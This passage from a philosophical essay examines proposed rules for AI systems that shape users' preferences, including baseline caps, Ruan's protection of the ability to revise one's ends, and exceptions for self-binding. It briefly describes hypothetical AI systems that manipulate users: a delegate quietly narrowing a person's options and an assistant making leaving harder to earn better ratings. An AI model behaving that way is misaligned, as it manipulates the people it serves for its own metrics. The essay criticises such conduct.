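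Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast people change, but it actually limits how far people are from the baseline. With a cap of 1 point, an app could lower her liking by a full point overnight without breaking the rule, while one that lowered it by a quarter of a point a month would break the rule in the fifth month. They could easily fix this by also capping the change from one month to the next.

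The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. This would let an AI reading tutor teach the woman whose village had no school, since a human teacher would also have made her want to read. They admit that a baseline without intervention is insufficient where a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. The designer then has to decide whose preferences are like that, which is the question that divided Nussbaum from her critics.

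Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints could even favour adaptation. It would limit conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as her passing wants and her lasting values. In her first months, Marta valued friendship but kept choosing to stay in. Going out more would have resolved the conflict, but it ended because she stopped caring about friends. Their own example works in the better direction, adjusting a person's goals to serve her deeper commitments. But their formula doesn't require this, because it measures only how much the layers disagree.

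### Keeping the ability to change one's mind

Ruan's theory gives more weight to people's ability to revise their ends. On this theory, people should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and be able to refuse a system or leave it. Ruan describes an AI delegate that faithfully pursues the goal a person gave it while gradually making it harder for her to change that goal. No rating would reveal this, because she gets what she asked for. Ruan treats protection from such narrowing as one of the minimum requirements that other benefits can't outweigh.

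Kanwal and Tran similarly propose that a system unsure of what a person wants should preserve her options, including her ability to form different beliefs and preferences. Under both proposals, a designer can protect people without first deciding which of their preferences are right. Marta's app would fail because it left her with fewer friends to go out with and less idea of what she was missing. A service that taught her to enjoy string quartets would usually pass, and so would the reading tutor, since someone who can read has more ways to find out that she was wrong.

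It is difficult to measure. A woman who hasn't changed her habits for five years may be stuck or may simply like them. An auditor could offer her good reasons and a real opportunity to do something else, and see whether she responds as readily as similar people who don't use the system. Ruan gives no formula and leaves measuring it to later work.

A subjectivist may also ask why the ability matters to someone who never wants to use it. If it benefits her anyway, it is an objective good, which would be consistent with Ruan's theory. A subjectivist could instead value the ability as insurance against wanting the wrong thing. Most people discover at some point that they have done so, and a system that makes this harder to discover has probably deprived some of its users of something they would have cared about. This gives a designer with a million users a good reason to preserve the ability,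 even if it gives no reason to think that a particular contented user has lost anything.

The rule also needs an exception for people who want to bind themselves. A nun who takes vows and a gambler who bans himself from a casino both make it harder to change their minds, and often have good reason to. So an assistant should be able to help Marta stick to a promise she asked it to enforce. The exception wouldn't cover an assistant that made leaving harder because users who can't easily leave give it better ratings.
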